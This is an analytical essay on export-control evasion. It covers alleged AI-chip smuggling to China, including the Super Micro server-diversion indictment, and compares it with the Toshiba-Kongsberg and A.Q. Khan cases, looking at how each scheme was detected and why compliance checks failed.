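Nobody knows how many AI chips are smuggled into China, and published estimates vary widely. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips there in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because little of the smuggling can be observed, so they inferred the number from reported deals and other indirect evidence.

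The Financial Times took a narrower approach in July 2025, using sales contracts, company filings and interviews with people who knew of the deals. It concluded that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's advanced chips had reached China in the previous three months or so. That would buy about 44,000 chips at the price Hsu agreed to pay Lenovo, about $23,000 each, but fewer of the newer B200s, which the newspaper found were in particular demand. The estimate cannot be confidently scaled up to an annual total because it is a minimum based on deals that reporters could trace.

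The prosecuted cases account for a small part of such numbers. The five cases together involve roughly 20,000 chips over about three years, assuming that every server held eight chips and that all of Lui's servers cost what he allegedly paid in one order, $7.6 million for 27. That total includes the chips that the authorities or the sellers stopped. Lennart Heim, an independent AI policy analyst, told The Wire China that quantities like Hsu's are unlikely to supply the largest training clusters but could equip research institutes or military users. Nvidia disputes the claim about military users and says that China has more than enough domestic chips for military use.

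None of these estimates separates the chips that needed an insider from those that did not. They are based on offers, contracts and equipment near the Chinese end of the supply chain, where a B200 that a corrupt manager released looks the same as one that a false buyer got by deceiving an honest company. Court records contain evidence about who knew, but only for schemes that failed. Those records undercount insiders if insiders are good at preventing discovery, but may overcount them if investigations of large companies tend to turn up more emails and witnesses than investigations of shell companies.

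A chip may also pass through four or five companies on its way to China, and an employee at any of them could be helping. Hsu's plea establishes what he told Lenovo, but not what workers at every warehouse and carrier along the route knew. Even with a proven insider, the shipment might have gone through without that person's help. To show that the insider was necessary, an investigator would have to know that the seller's honest staff would otherwise have refused the shipment, and in most of these cases nobody tested that.

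## Defeating a company's own inspections: the Super Micro server case

The Super Micro case comes closer to such a test. US prosecutors allege that the company's compliance team held up server shipments to a customer in Southeast Asia, and that a co-founder and the head of the Taiwan office then worked to get them released. The servers contained Nvidia's H100, H200 and B200 chips and allegedly went on to China while inspectors counted dummy servers in the customer's warehouse.

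A federal court in Manhattan unsealed the indictment on March 19, 2026. It charges three men with conspiring to break export controls, smuggle goods out of the United States and defraud the government, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York (*Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*). Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang has never appeared in court, so no court has tested the accusations against those two.

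### What each man's position allowed

Liaw founded Super Micro in 1993 with Charles Liang, who is still its chief executive, and Liang's wife, Sara Liu. He resigned around the time of a government investigation into the company's accounting and returned as a consultant in May 2021 (Gerut, 2026, *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*). He became a full-time executive in August 2022 and a director again in December 2023 (Fortune, 2026). Prosecutors date the start of the scheme to about October 2023.

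As senior vice president of business development, Liaw could bring in a large new customer without surprising anyone. As a director, he sat on the board, which oversees the company's managers, including those responsible for compliance. An employee who held a shipment to one of Liaw's customers was delaying revenue that a founder wanted, which would have put pressure on the employee even if Liaw never gave a direct order.

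Chang, who is not the Nvidia manager of the same name in the Keelung case, worked in Taiwan, where Super Micro has facilities that the servers passed through. Prosecutors call him a general manager, but Supermicro's *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) calls him a sales manager. A general manager would normally have some say over an office's staff and goods, as well as its customers, so each side has a reason to prefer the title it uses. Under either title, Chang worked much closer to the customer than the compliance staff in California did, and visiting auditors may well have relied on him for introductions.

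Sun was a contract broker for Super Micro. Prosecutors describe him as a "fixer" who helped arrange orders and hide the scheme. He had no authority to approve sales, but he could do things at a warehouse that would have been risky for a well-known executive, such as relabeling boxes or pretending to be someone else.

### From a purchase order to unmarked boxes

Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang, working with brokers who had customers in China, told executives at a Southeast Asian company what to order, which a customer usually decides for itself. The indictment identifies the company only as "Company-1". BLB&G, the law firm representing Super Micro's shareholders in a lawsuit, says in *City of Hialeah Employees' Retirement System v. Super Micro Computer, Inc* that the servers went through Thailand.

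Company-1 placed the purchase orders in its own name. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States and shipped them to its own facilities in Taiwan. The servers then went to Company-1 in Southeast Asia, where a logistics company allegedly repacked them in unmarked boxes before they left for China.

The plain boxes hid the contents from carriers and customs officers. Repacking would also have left Company-1 with the manufacturer's original boxes, which may have been reused for the dummy servers. Prosecutors say some of those servers were later in Super Micro packaging.

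The defendants, Company-1's executives and the brokers allegedly coordinated all this through encrypted messaging apps, where they discussed how many servers to order, where in China to deliver them, and how to keep the compliance team and US authorities from finding out. Sales to Southeast Asia generally needed no license at the time, so Super Micro's own staff were the main obstacle.

Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. That figure counts all sales, whether or not the servers reached China. The City of Hialeah Employees' Retirement System, a pension fund that owned Super Micro shares, says most of them did, citing the indictment in its *Complaint for Violations of the Federal Securities Laws* (2026). Prosecutors say that in the busiest period, between late April and mid-May 2025, at least $510 million worth of American-assembled servers went to China,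 equal to about a fifth of Company-1's purchases over the two years.

Messages quoted in the indictment suggest that the rush was meant to beat new export restrictions. RedState's *$510M AI Smuggling Case Blows Hole in U.S. Export Controls on China* (2026) reports that somebody shared a White House announcement about the restrictions and urged colleagues to "speed these up before May 13!" The message probably referred to the AI Diffusion Rule, which was due to take effect in mid-May but was later abandoned.

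The message proves little by itself, because companies may lawfully hurry a shipment to a real customer before the rules change. It is incriminating only if the sender knew that Company-1 was not the real customer, so messages about delivery addresses in China are likely to matter much more at a trial.

Lui, the California reseller, allegedly paid about $281,000 per server. At that price, $2.5 billion would buy roughly 8,900 servers, or 71,000 chips if each server held eight. The number is probably lower because servers with B200s cost more. Even half of 71,000 would exceed the roughly 20,000 chips in the Hao Global, Janford Realtor, Thai, California and Keelung cases combined. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, an FBI official refers to "hundreds of servers" reaching Chinese customers. That looks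 too low, since $510 million alone would buy about 1,800 servers at Lui's price.

### How the company's checks allegedly failed

Super Micro had reasons to be careful about customers in the region. In April 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese universities and research institutes had obtained Nvidia chips inside servers from Super Micro and other manufacturers. That December, according to Reuters and The Information, Nvidia was asking Super Micro and other big distributors to check whether customers in Southeast Asia still had their servers. Nvidia made the request after the Commerce Department asked how its chips were getting into China. In its complaint, the pension fund cites these reports to argue that Super Micro misled investors.

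The first check was Super Micro's internal approval of each server allocation, for which it wanted evidence that Company-1 was the end user. The defendants and Company-1's executives allegedly supplied false documents and records, and sent false messages supporting them. If prosecutors are right, a compliance officer who doubted the paperwork would have asked the same colleagues who had helped write it.

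The compliance team became suspicious anyway. As Company-1's purchases grew, the team put holds on shipments and started audits, according to Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, which summarizes the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly took steps to remove the holds and undermine the audits.

The compliance team had noticed something odd about Company-1 but could not establish what, and the sales continued. If the team was already stopping shipments, a commentator quoted in Fortune (2026) was only partly right to say that the compliance function apparently did not detect the scheme. A hold delays a shipment while someone investigates, but it is a much weaker safeguard if executives who want the sale can press for its release or influence the findings.

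One question was whether Company-1 had enough data-center capacity for so many servers. A server with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts at full load, so 2,000 of them would need about 20 megawatts before cooling, roughly ten times as much as the Keelung order would have needed. Chang allegedly helped produce false lease agreements to show that Company-1 had the capacity. A lease is weak evidence because it is easy to fake. The landlord or the electricity company could have said whether the space and power existed, and neither had any obvious reason to lie.

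The indictment alleges that Chang also arranged for a "friendly" auditor. That would undermine the whole inspection process, since an audit is supposed to provide a check that doesn't rely on the sales staff. Either a manager influenced which Super Micro colleague examined his own customer, or the auditor came from an outside firm and the company paid for independence it did not get.

Prosecutors say Chang also worked with Company-1's executives to manage access during the audits. Controlling access can be as useful as choosing the auditor, because even an honest auditor sees only the rooms the hosts open. It also gives the hosts time to prepare. Auditors who arrive unannounced at a foreign warehouse may find nobody there to let them in, so somebody at the site usually has to know when they are coming.

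EconoTimes reports that the compliance team recorded 2,107 servers in August 2025. Prosecutors allege that the machines were dummies and that the real ones had already gone to China. They published photographs of some of the replicas in a warehouse that Company-1 rented. EconoTimes adds that, according to the indictment, one auditor was away, staying with a buyer in Southeast Asia.

The count was precise, but it could not distinguish servers from replicas, since a replica takes up as much space as a server and can carry a serial number. Prosecutors say the defendants staged thousands of replicas, which would have taken a good deal of money and labor, though not much compared with the price of the real machines.

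The count would have left much of Company-1's $2.5 billion in purchases unexplained even if all 2,107 servers in the warehouse had been genuine. To be worth that much, the servers would have to have cost nearly $1.2 million each, over four times what Lui allegedly paid. Some of the purchases may have come after August, and the audit may have covered only certain orders or one of several locations.

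The auditors might also have asked why the servers were in a warehouse. AI servers are expensive and lose value quickly, so a company that needed thousands of them would want to start using them. Construction delays, which are common at data centers, could explain why some machines were still in their boxes, but Company-1 had leases that supposedly showed it had room to run them. Storage suited the alleged scheme because nobody expects a boxed server to be switched on, and switching on a dummy would have exposed it.

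Liaw signed the company's annual report on August 28, 2025, the same month as the audit. The report warned investors that Super Micro could face penalties if it failed to comply with restrictions on dealing with certain countries and companies. The company had published similar warnings before, but if the allegations are true, Liaw knew of a specific violation when he signed this report.

An outside buyer could have forged the leases and, with enough money, built the replicas. But only an insider could have argued within Super Micro for the release of a shipment, and an outsider would have had great difficulty getting a sympathetic auditor assigned. English and his associates lost their Thai order when staff put it on hold, whereas Company-1 allegedly had a director and a manager working on its behalf past that stage.

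### The Commerce Department's inspection

The same dummy servers were used again a few months later. In December 2025, the Commerce Department arranged a post-shipment verification of the servers that Company-1 had bought and was supposedly still storing.

Prosecutors say that Sun and another broker prepared the warehouse beforehand by taking dummies out of their boxes, using a hair dryer to remove and attach labels and serial-number stickers, and repacking the dummies in Super Micro boxes. Heat softens the glue, so a sticker is more likely to come off in one piece and stick somewhere else. The two men were probably matching the dummies to the machines on the department's list, which may not have been the ones the company's auditors had counted in August.

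Surveillance cameras recorded the work. EconoTimes dates the recording to December 18, 2025, the day before the inspection. The published stills are strong evidence that somebody staged the warehouse. Prosecutors identify the people in them as Sun and the other broker, and the stills don't show what Liaw or Chang knew about the preparations.

Sun then allegedly answered the inspectors' questions while posing as an assistant at a law firm that represented Company-1. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reports that, according to the indictment, he made false statements to a Commerce Department officer. The disguise was shrewd because it explained why he was there and why he could speak for the buyer, and it excused him from knowing technical answers. A call to the law firm might have exposed him if the firm was honest.

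The inspection had an advantage over the company's audits because Liaw and Chang could not choose the officer or ask their colleagues to drop the matter. But the officer had to visit a site that Company-1 controlled, at a time the hosts knew, and look at labels they had been able to move. A check of the identity stored in a server's electronics would have been much harder to fake than a check of the sticker on its case.

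Prosecutors describe the staging as an attempt to pass the inspection but have not said whether it fooled the officer. The grand jury indicted all three men three months later, on March 17, 2026.

### What Sun admitted and what remains alleged

Sun pleaded not guilty, then changed his plea on October 8, 2026, to guilty on four counts: conspiracy to violate export controls, to smuggle goods from the United States, to defraud the country, and to obstruct justice. The first three match the charges prosecutors announced in March. Constantin (2026) reports in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* that the plea was part of a deal with prosecutors.

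The table gives each defendant's position as of early December 2026.

| Defendant | Role at Super Micro | Plea | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wally Liaw | Co-founder, director and senior vice president | Not guilty | Trial in 2027; reports differ on the date |
| Steven Chang | General manager in Taiwan, according to prosecutors | None; he remains at large | None while he is absent |
| Willy Sun | Contractor and broker | Guilty on four counts | Sentencing on September 8, 2027 |

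Sun's plea makes it fairly certain that he took part in a scheme to send Super Micro servers to China, but it doesn't establish who else did. A conspiracy needs at least two people, but the other person could have been the broker in the surveillance pictures or somebody at Company-1. American courts generally do not let a jury treat one defendant's guilty plea as proof that another is guilty. The allegations about lifting holds, choosing an auditor and preparing false leases concern Liaw and Chang, and neither has admitted to them.

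Sun's testimony could matter more than his plea. EconoTimes reports that his plea agreement requires him to provide information and testify if prosecutors ask. It dates the agreement to November 12, more than a month after Reuters reported the plea. If he testifies, he could tell a jury who gave him instructions and what Liaw knew. Liaw's lawyers would no doubt point out that Sun hopes for a lighter sentence. Sun is under home detention in New York. His sentencing falls after both reported dates for Liaw's trial, so the judge can consider how much he helped.

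Liaw's lawyer, Guy Petrillo, told Fortune (2026) that his client "looks forward to clearing his good name." Liaw's trial was originally due in November 2026. At a hearing in June, his lawyer revealed that a federal grand jury had subpoenaed Super Micro for documents, and argued that the documents could help the defense. Gerut reported in August that the trial would begin in March 2027. EconoTimes reported on December 1 that Liaw is due in court on May 3, 2027. The later date may reflect a second postponement, although EconoTimes does not call it the start of the trial.

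Prosecutors say Chang lives in Taiwan. Several of the most specific allegations about the audits are against him. In his absence, prosecutors would have to prove those events through messages, documents and other witnesses, and Liaw's lawyers could more easily blame Chang.

### Super Micro's defense and its board's investigation

Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro, and the company says it was a victim. When the charges became public, it put Liaw and Chang on leave and ended Sun's contract. Liaw resigned from the board the next day. In a March 26 letter, Liang wrote that he was "deeply saddened and shocked" and that the men had deceived the company. Super Micro cut its remaining ties with all three and promoted Deanna Luna to acting chief compliance officer.

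The indictment partly supports this account. Prosecutors describe the compliance team as a target of the deception, and nobody would need to build thousands of replicas to fool a team that was part of the scheme. But one of the accused men was a founder and director of the company, and another ran or helped run its Taiwan office. The law can also attribute what employees learn in their work to their employer.

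On August 20, 2026, the company published the results of an investigation led by two independent directors, Scott Angel and Tally Liu. The law firm Munger, Tolles & Olson carried it out with the consulting firm AlixPartners. According to Supermicro (2026), the investigators reviewed the transactions in the indictment and a selection of sales to other customers who bought restricted products. They found no evidence that any current member of senior management knew of the alleged scheme or of any actual diversion. They also concluded that the compliance staff had acted in good faith.

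The wording is narrower than it first appears. "Current" members of senior management do not include Liaw, who had left five months earlier. The company also says the investigators did not find that it had directly sold controlled products to known restricted parties or locations. This could be accurate even if every allegation in the indictment is true, because in the scheme prosecutors describe, Super Micro sold to Company-1, which was neither in China nor known to be a restricted party.

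The investigation led to dismissals. Super Micro said it had taken action against several employees in sales, technical support and business development, which was Liaw's department, for breaking company policies or its code of conduct. This suggests that improper conduct went beyond the two indicted employees, but the others may have broken policies without knowing about smuggling. The company's description would cover both a salesperson who skipped a required form and one who helped hide where a server was going.

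Mark Newman, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, told Gerut that the company had basically said "nothing to see here". His complaint is reasonable, since the announcement contained no details about Company-1, the holds or the August count, which would have shown whether senior managers failed to notice the problem or had no realistic way to discover it.

Company-1's purchases of $2.5 billion equal about 7 percent of the roughly $37 billion in revenue that Super Micro reported for its 2024 and 2025 fiscal years, though the periods do not match exactly. Senior managers would probably have known of a customer that large, but they could still have believed that it was using the servers itself.

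They could not have detected the diversion from the company's published sales figures. On May 6, 2025, during the weeks when prosecutors say $510 million of servers went to China, the company's finance chief told investors that China had accounted for less than 1 percent of sales in the previous quarter. He may have been reporting the company's records accurately. If those records listed sales by the customer's location, they would have included Company-1's servers in sales to Southeast Asia.

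Super Micro's auditor, Ernst & Young, resigned in 2024, saying it could no longer rely on the company's management. In an internal review, a special committee then examined 11 export transactions, among other matters. It found weaknesses in documentation, tracking and training, but no evidence that anyone at the company had tried to get around export controls. The alleged sales to Company-1 were under way at the time, but National Law Review points out that the committee was mainly looking at shipments that might have gone to Russia.

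Investigations outside the company are continuing. In June 2026 Super Micro disclosed subpoenas from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, and from federal prosecutors in Manhattan, Brooklyn and Los Angeles. A subpoena demands evidence but does not accuse the recipient of wrongdoing. The commission has asked for documents about customers, including Company-1, so it may learn more about how Super Micro approved the sales than the board has published.

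## How the schemes were discovered

The Toshiba Machine sale was discovered when Hitori Kumagai, who had helped arrange it for the trading firm Wako Koeki, reported it to CoCom at the end of December 1985, four years and eight months after the parties signed the contract. Nobody had detected it from the license application. The Khan network had been selling centrifuge equipment for about 15 years when the authorities stopped a shipment to Libya in October 2003. Most of the AI chip schemes were discovered sooner, although it is often unclear what first drew investigators to them.

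### Kumagai's letter to CoCom

Kumagai, whose real first name is Kazuo, had studied Russian and spent 22 years in trade with communist countries, ten of them in Moscow. According to Wicken, he was representing Wako Koeki there when Soviet officials asked the firm to find a maker of milling machines. He later worked at the Baltic Shipyard while engineers from Japan and Norway installed the machines.

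According to Kumagai, Toshiba Machine's engineers installed two of the four nine-axis machines in the yard's propeller factory. The other two went to the main plant, where the engineers could not go. Soviet workers watched the engineers during the day and repeated each step on the other two machines at night. Kumagai could therefore tell CoCom where the machines were and what they cut. No Western inspector could have gone to see this.

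Kumagai had also handled later supplies. The Tokyo District Court (1988) found that Toshiba Machine's staff, working through him, used an unwitting employee of another trading company to carry parts and programs to Wako Koeki's Moscow office. An employee of the Baltic plant collected them around July 6, 1984.

Kumagai explained his motives in The Christian Science Monitor's *Toshiba whistle-blower defends decision to expose company*, a July 1987 interview. He said he was angry that years of "dirty work" for Wako Koeki had not brought him the promotion he thought he deserved. His anger made him think again about sales that already troubled him. Kumagai says he resigned about six months before writing the letter, while Wicken says the firm dismissed him. For a while he kept quiet and considered a job outside trade, such as police patrolman.

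According to Wrubel, Japanese officials said that Kumagai had threatened in December 1985 to reveal the sales unless someone paid him, and that he wrote to CoCom when nobody did. Kumagai angrily denied attempting blackmail. It is hard to tell who was right, but the accusation does little to discredit his information, since the threat would have been worthless if the sales had never happened. If the accusation is true, the two companies also knew he might talk even before the Japanese ministry began asking questions.

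Kumagai later disputed one of the worst accusations against Toshiba Machine, arguing that its machines could not have cut the propellers of Soviet submarines that entered service in 1984 because they were not yet working properly. As a participant, he had reason to play down the damage, but he would probably not have volunteered this argument if he had been set on ruining the company.

### How American and Norwegian evidence confirmed the sale

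Pentagon officials said a series of clues, not a letter, led them to the sale. In a version described by King's College London, the Defense Department noticed that Soviet submarines had become quieter and combined this with other evidence. The CIA officer's chronology in *The Toshiba Case* begins in early to mid-1986, with intelligence that the Soviet Union had acquired a large number of important machine tools. The published text never mentions Kumagai, but the CIA removed several passages before releasing it.

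Kumagai's letter to CoCom probably started the search, since the United States was a member and the first intelligence in the chronology came within months of the letter. He reportedly also went to the US embassy in Tokyo by the summer of 1986. The Pentagon's clues may still have been genuine, because officials would have wanted to check a letter from a former employee with a grievance. They could not have identified the company that made the machines from quieter submarines alone.

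Japan rejected American approaches in 1986, relying in part on information from Toshiba. In January 1987 the United States presented its evidence against Toshiba and Kongsberg at a CoCom meeting in Paris. A senior Defense Department official had told the CIA that he knew Kongsberg and that it was clean, but he changed his mind when he saw the agency's evidence.

Wicken writes that Norwegian officials initially took the news calmly because Washington often pursued suspected violations and most cases caused little political trouble. They began a serious investigation in February or March. Their findings were also evidence against Toshiba Machine, because Kongsberg had sent its nine-axis controllers to Japan for fitting. Toshiba Machine's employees, who could burn their own company's documents, had no way to destroy the ones in Norway.

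Japanese police then seized documents and employees' diaries from Toshiba Machine and questioned its staff, one of them for 22 days, according to The Christian Science Monitor. The police obtained admissions, but the three-year limit for prosecuting the machine sales had expired before the arrests, so the defendants faced trial only over parts and software, the Los Angeles Times reported.

The authorities narrowly missed the time limit for prosecuting the machine exports. By Kumagai's dates, the last two five-axis machines left Japan in May 1984, and police arrested two Toshiba Machine executives in late May 1987. A serious investigation a few months earlier could probably have covered at least the five-axis machines. The parts and programs that reached Moscow through Kumagai in July 1984 were just recent enough to prosecute.

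### The Tinners and the BBC China

Western intelligence services knew that Khan was buying nuclear technology long before they could stop him from selling it. Because most of the parts looked ordinary, the authorities needed someone to tell them which shipment mattered, and the Tinners were well placed to do so.

Albright and Rietz attended the Tinner family's trial in 2012. Friedrich told the court that he had first contacted the CIA on his own and later brought in his sons, Urs and Marco. On June 18, 2003, they signed a $1 million contract with Big Black River Technologies, a CIA front company.

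The CIA also paid them a daily rate and fees, and bought valves they had made for Khan's network but could no longer sell. The network had ordered 1,500 valves at up to 2,000 Swiss francs each, or up to 3 million francs in total. The price the CIA paid for the valves is unknown, and Marco said the agency still owed the family money.

Less than four months after the contract, the authorities diverted the BBC China to the Italian port of Taranto and removed five containers of centrifuge parts bound for Libya. According to an Associated Press report in Dawn, Urs claimed in a Swiss television documentary that he had tipped off US intelligence about the delivery. He also claimed to have sabotaged enrichment equipment so that it would fail when first used.

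His claim about the tip is plausible, since he had worked at SCOPE, the Malaysian factory that made the parts. But he made it while waiting to learn whether Swiss prosecutors would charge him, so he had a strong reason to emphasize his help. The CIA refused to discuss him. An ordinary customs search would probably have missed the parts, which even Malaysia's nuclear experts could not identify from photographs.

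In December 2003 Libya announced that it was giving up its nuclear weapons program. The seized containers had made it much harder for Libya to conceal how far the program had gone. The Associated Press says the seizure forced Libya to admit the program's existence, but that is probably too strong, because Libyan officials had begun secret talks with Britain and the United States in March, seven months before the seizure.

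Investigators then learned far more from Libya's disclosures than they had from the ship. The ship's five containers held parts from one Malaysian factory. The equipment and documents in Libya led investigators to suppliers in other countries and to the trade in drawings and training.

Accounts differ on when Urs began to cooperate. According to some media reports, he was working with the CIA by 2000 or 2001. His father's answers at the trial suggested that the family's cooperation began only in 2003, and Urs did not contradict him. Wagner also dates the recruitment to 2003.

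The difference matters because SCOPE's work for Tahir began in 2001 and its four shipments left Malaysia between December 2002 and August 2003. If Urs was already an informant in 2001, the CIA may have watched almost the entire production run and let some deliveries through to learn more about the network. If he began in June 2003, the agency had much less chance to stop the earlier shipments.

The contract is the best evidence for the 2003 date, and the crimes the Tinners admitted also end in June of that year. But informal contact could have preceded the contract, and the family negotiated the admission with prosecutors. Swiss law forbids citizens to work for foreign intelligence services, so the Tinners also had a reason to say little about any earlier contact. The Swiss government ordered about 900,000 files in the case destroyed, including any that showed the family's connection to the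 CIA. Copies of some records survived, but they have not publicly settled the date.

The Swiss judges doubted that the Tinners had acted out of conscience. They thought the family mainly wanted money, at a time when Tahir was slow to pay, and feared what would happen if it refused to help. They also asked why the Tinners had not gone to the authorities years earlier, and complained that the family would not explain how much its cooperation had contributed. The doubts about motive are reasonable, but an informant who wants money can still provide accurate information.

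### What started the AI chip investigations

Prosecutors in the chip cases have published a lot of evidence, but they have not always said what led them to investigate. What prompted scrutiny is clearest for the Thai order, which the sellers' own staff stopped.

In the Hao Global case, BIS agents detained a shipment in Atlanta four months after Hsu's first purchase, but it is unclear what led them to it. Investigators later had bank records, which are especially useful because, although Hsu could lie to Lenovo about his customer, he could not change the bank's record of who had paid him.

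Super Micro's compliance team was suspicious of Company-1 before the government inspected its warehouse. Surveillance video from the warehouse recorded what inspectors would normally never see. The indictment came only three months after the inspection. That is a short time to gather messages and leases from several countries, so the investigation may well have begun earlier.

It is also unclear whether Super Micro or the prosecutors first noticed the problem in the Keelung case, although the company says its cooperation led to the arrests of two former employees.

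Reporters have found some chips through notices that Chinese public institutions publish about what they want to buy or have bought. Yang (2026), in *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show*, used such records to identify purchases by universities under US restrictions. Reuters had reported similar purchases in 2024.

Procurement records are useful because the exporter has no part in writing them. They are less useful for finding an insider, since a notice may list the university and the chip without showing how the chip reached China. A tender may also never lead to a delivery, and a careful buyer could leave out the chip model or buy through a private company.

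None of the chip prosecutions is publicly known to have begun with a tip from an insider like Kumagai. Sun agreed to cooperate only after prosecutors had charged him. But prosecutors often protect informants' identities, so some of these cases may have begun with a tip.

### Which checks found the schemes

The table compares what each kind of check contributed.

| Source of discovery | Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg | Khan's sales to Libya | AI chips |
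|---|---|---|---|
| Insider | Kumagai's letter | The Tinners, by June 2003 at the latest | No public example of a first tip |
| Intelligence service | Helped confirm the sale in 1986 and 1987 | Found the shipment with the Tinners' help | No public example |
| Company check | None known | None known | Stopped the Thai order; raised suspicions at Super Micro |
| Routine license review | None | None known | None known; most of the sales needed no license |
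| Government inspection | None | Seizure at Taranto, after intelligence work | Detention in Atlanta; warehouse visit in December 2025 |

Routine license review did not expose any of these schemes. Toshiba Machine's application gave the ministry's export inspectors a fair chance to catch the scheme, but Wrubel reports that none of them questioned the license. The Nomos Corporation, a Washington firm that studied Japan's export controls, says officials largely trusted companies to apply truthfully. Customs officers could not make up for this because, according to Wicken, Japan, Norway and the United States all lacked customs services equipped to check exports physically. The chip cases are a weaker test of license review because nobody had to apply for a license, so officials had no applications to examine.

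The discovery of one scheme can prompt investigators to look for earlier violations. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Special Japanese team probes illegal technology transfers*, a unit set up in July 1987, after the Toshiba revelations, reviewed past records. Its work led to charges against two other trading firms for illegally selling electronic machinery to China. The Norwegian police similarly found Kongsberg's earlier violations only after the Toshiba case prompted them to look.

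These cases cannot show how many schemes succeeded, because undiscovered schemes are not prosecuted. Kumagai called the Toshiba sale "only the tip of the iceberg" in quantity and said he had named other companies in his letter, though he admitted having no proof against them. The later discoveries in Norway and Japan partly support him because they revealed more violations, but they do not show what share went undetected. The known cases may also exaggerate how often insiders talk, since schemes whose participants all kept quiet were less likely to be discovered. Governments may have stopped other schemes without announcing it.

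### Rewards for reporting chip smuggling

Some members of the US Congress want to pay insiders to come forward. Senators Mike Rounds, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act in April 2025. Under the bill, BIS would run a program that pays people who report export violations 10 to 30 percent of the resulting fines. The bill would also protect them from retaliation by their employers. The program is modeled on that of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays the same percentages for tips about securities fraud. Unless the bill becomes law before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

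The rewards could be very large, because a civil fine for an export violation can reach twice the value of the transaction. For Hsu's $55.6 million order, the maximum fine would be about $111 million and the reward between $11 million and $33 million. That could be more than smugglers pay for silence. Prosecutors put the whole Keelung group's profit at only $21.2 million, part of which allegedly paid for a manager's silence.

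A percentage of a fine is worth little, however, if the violator cannot pay. A shell company such as Hao Global may have few assets by the time investigators reach it, and a manufacturer that prosecutors regard as a victim may pay no fine. The incentive to report would therefore be strongest for employees of a large company that was itself liable.

Another difficulty is that the people who know most have often taken part. Kumagai handled some of the illegal goods, and the Tinners made centrifuge parts for years. The Securities and Exchange Commission does not reward anyone convicted of a crime related to the case they reported. This rule keeps ringleaders from profiting twice, but a junior employee who has relabeled a few boxes may decide it is safer to say nothing. Many potential informants in chip cases also work for companies in Asia, where an American law against retaliation would give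 them little protection.

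## When governments and senior managers fail to check

Kumagai's letter to CoCom at the end of 1985 gave Japan's government an early chance to expose the Toshiba Machine sale. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI), which had licensed the export, made inquiries in 1986 and found nothing wrong. A year later the police got admissions from Toshiba Machine.

When officials miss something this serious, they may have taken a bribe or have a conflict of interest. Or their office may have too few people to look closely, or superiors who care more about exports than controls. These causes can look the same from outside, because any of them can lead an office to grant a license it should have refused or to let an inquiry end without result.

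Bribery, conflicts of interest and staff shortages require different evidence. To prove bribery, an investigator has to find the payment and what it bought. A conflict of interest is easier to prove because it exists as soon as the relationship does, but its existence doesn't show that it changed anyone's decision. An overstretched office tends to be careless with every company, so a staff shortage is a poor explanation for leniency toward only one.

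Outright bribery of officials is the least documented of these. The most specific claim in any of the cases is that North Korea paid two Pakistani generals, and nobody has confirmed it.

### Japan's trade ministry

MITI judged the 1981 application on its paperwork. The form described a machine that CoCom's rules allowed, so the ministry had no obvious reason to refer the sale to the other members. But the model did not appear in Toshiba Machine's brochures. That would have justified asking the company about it, though it would not have proved fraud, since toolmakers also build to order.

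MITI's examiners had little time to ask questions. The ministry reportedly had only a few dozen of them for about 200,000 export applications a year. If those numbers are roughly right, each examiner handled several thousand applications a year and could spend well under an hour on each. That was a heavier load than even West Germany's overstretched licensing office had in 1988.

Staffing only partly explains the failure, because an office short of time can still choose which applications to check closely. A large machine tool bound for Leningrad deserved more scrutiny than most. MITI also promoted Japanese industry, including machine tool makers, so its examiners worked for a ministry that wanted such sales to succeed.

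No public evidence suggests that anyone bribed the officials. Toshiba Machine brought in C. Itoh because officials were already watching Wako Koeki. This suggests that it had not bribed them, since it would have had less reason to hide from officials it had paid. The ministry took the word of Toshiba Machine, a famous manufacturer, even though it was suspicious enough to watch a small trading firm.

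The 1986 inquiry failed mainly because MITI questioned the company under suspicion, whose employees lied. Officials could have looked into the Norwegian controllers, since Toshiba Machine made its own and would have had trouble explaining why a simple boring machine needed foreign ones. Kumagai could also have told them what was in the Soviet shipyard. Japanese officials later accused him of blackmail, and if they already believed that in 1986, it would have given them a convenient reason to discount him.

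MITI was also reviewing its own decision. If it found that Toshiba Machine had lied, it would have to admit that it had licensed the sale. The ministry therefore had a conflict of interest, even if no official stood to gain personally. The police had not licensed the sale, so they had no decision to defend. The best explanation for the evidence is that a small office in a ministry that favored exports trusted the company, and that the ministry was then reluctant to look hard at its own mistake.

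### West Germany before the reforms

West German officials had less legal freedom to refuse export licences. Under the country's 1961 foreign trade law, companies were free to export by default, so the licensing office had to justify a refusal. An exporter that disagreed could appeal, as H+H Metalform did over its flow-forming machine.

H+H lost that appeal, so the office did not approve applications automatically. But the office then approved the firm's next application, for an equally capable machine. Even overstretched staff could have compared the two forms in minutes. The office seems to have had no routine for such comparisons, and hiring more staff would not necessarily have created one.

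The H+H case also involved a conflict of interest, because Guenter Welzien's former colleagues in the licensing office may have found it harder to refuse a firm he was advising. The firm's more favorable rulings don't prove this, since he could have won them by knowing which arguments worked. It is well documented that Welzien sold advice after leaving the office, but not that any serving official sold decisions.

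No one had to bribe the substitute official to whom Welzien steered the firm, either. The official apparently approved exports because he believed in them, and Welzien knew it.

The government tightened the system after a scandal in early 1989 over Imhausen-Chemie, a German company that had helped Libya build a chemical weapons plant at Rabta. It hired more licensing staff and in 1992 moved licensing to a separate export office. It also began requiring companies to name a member of top management as personally responsible for exports.

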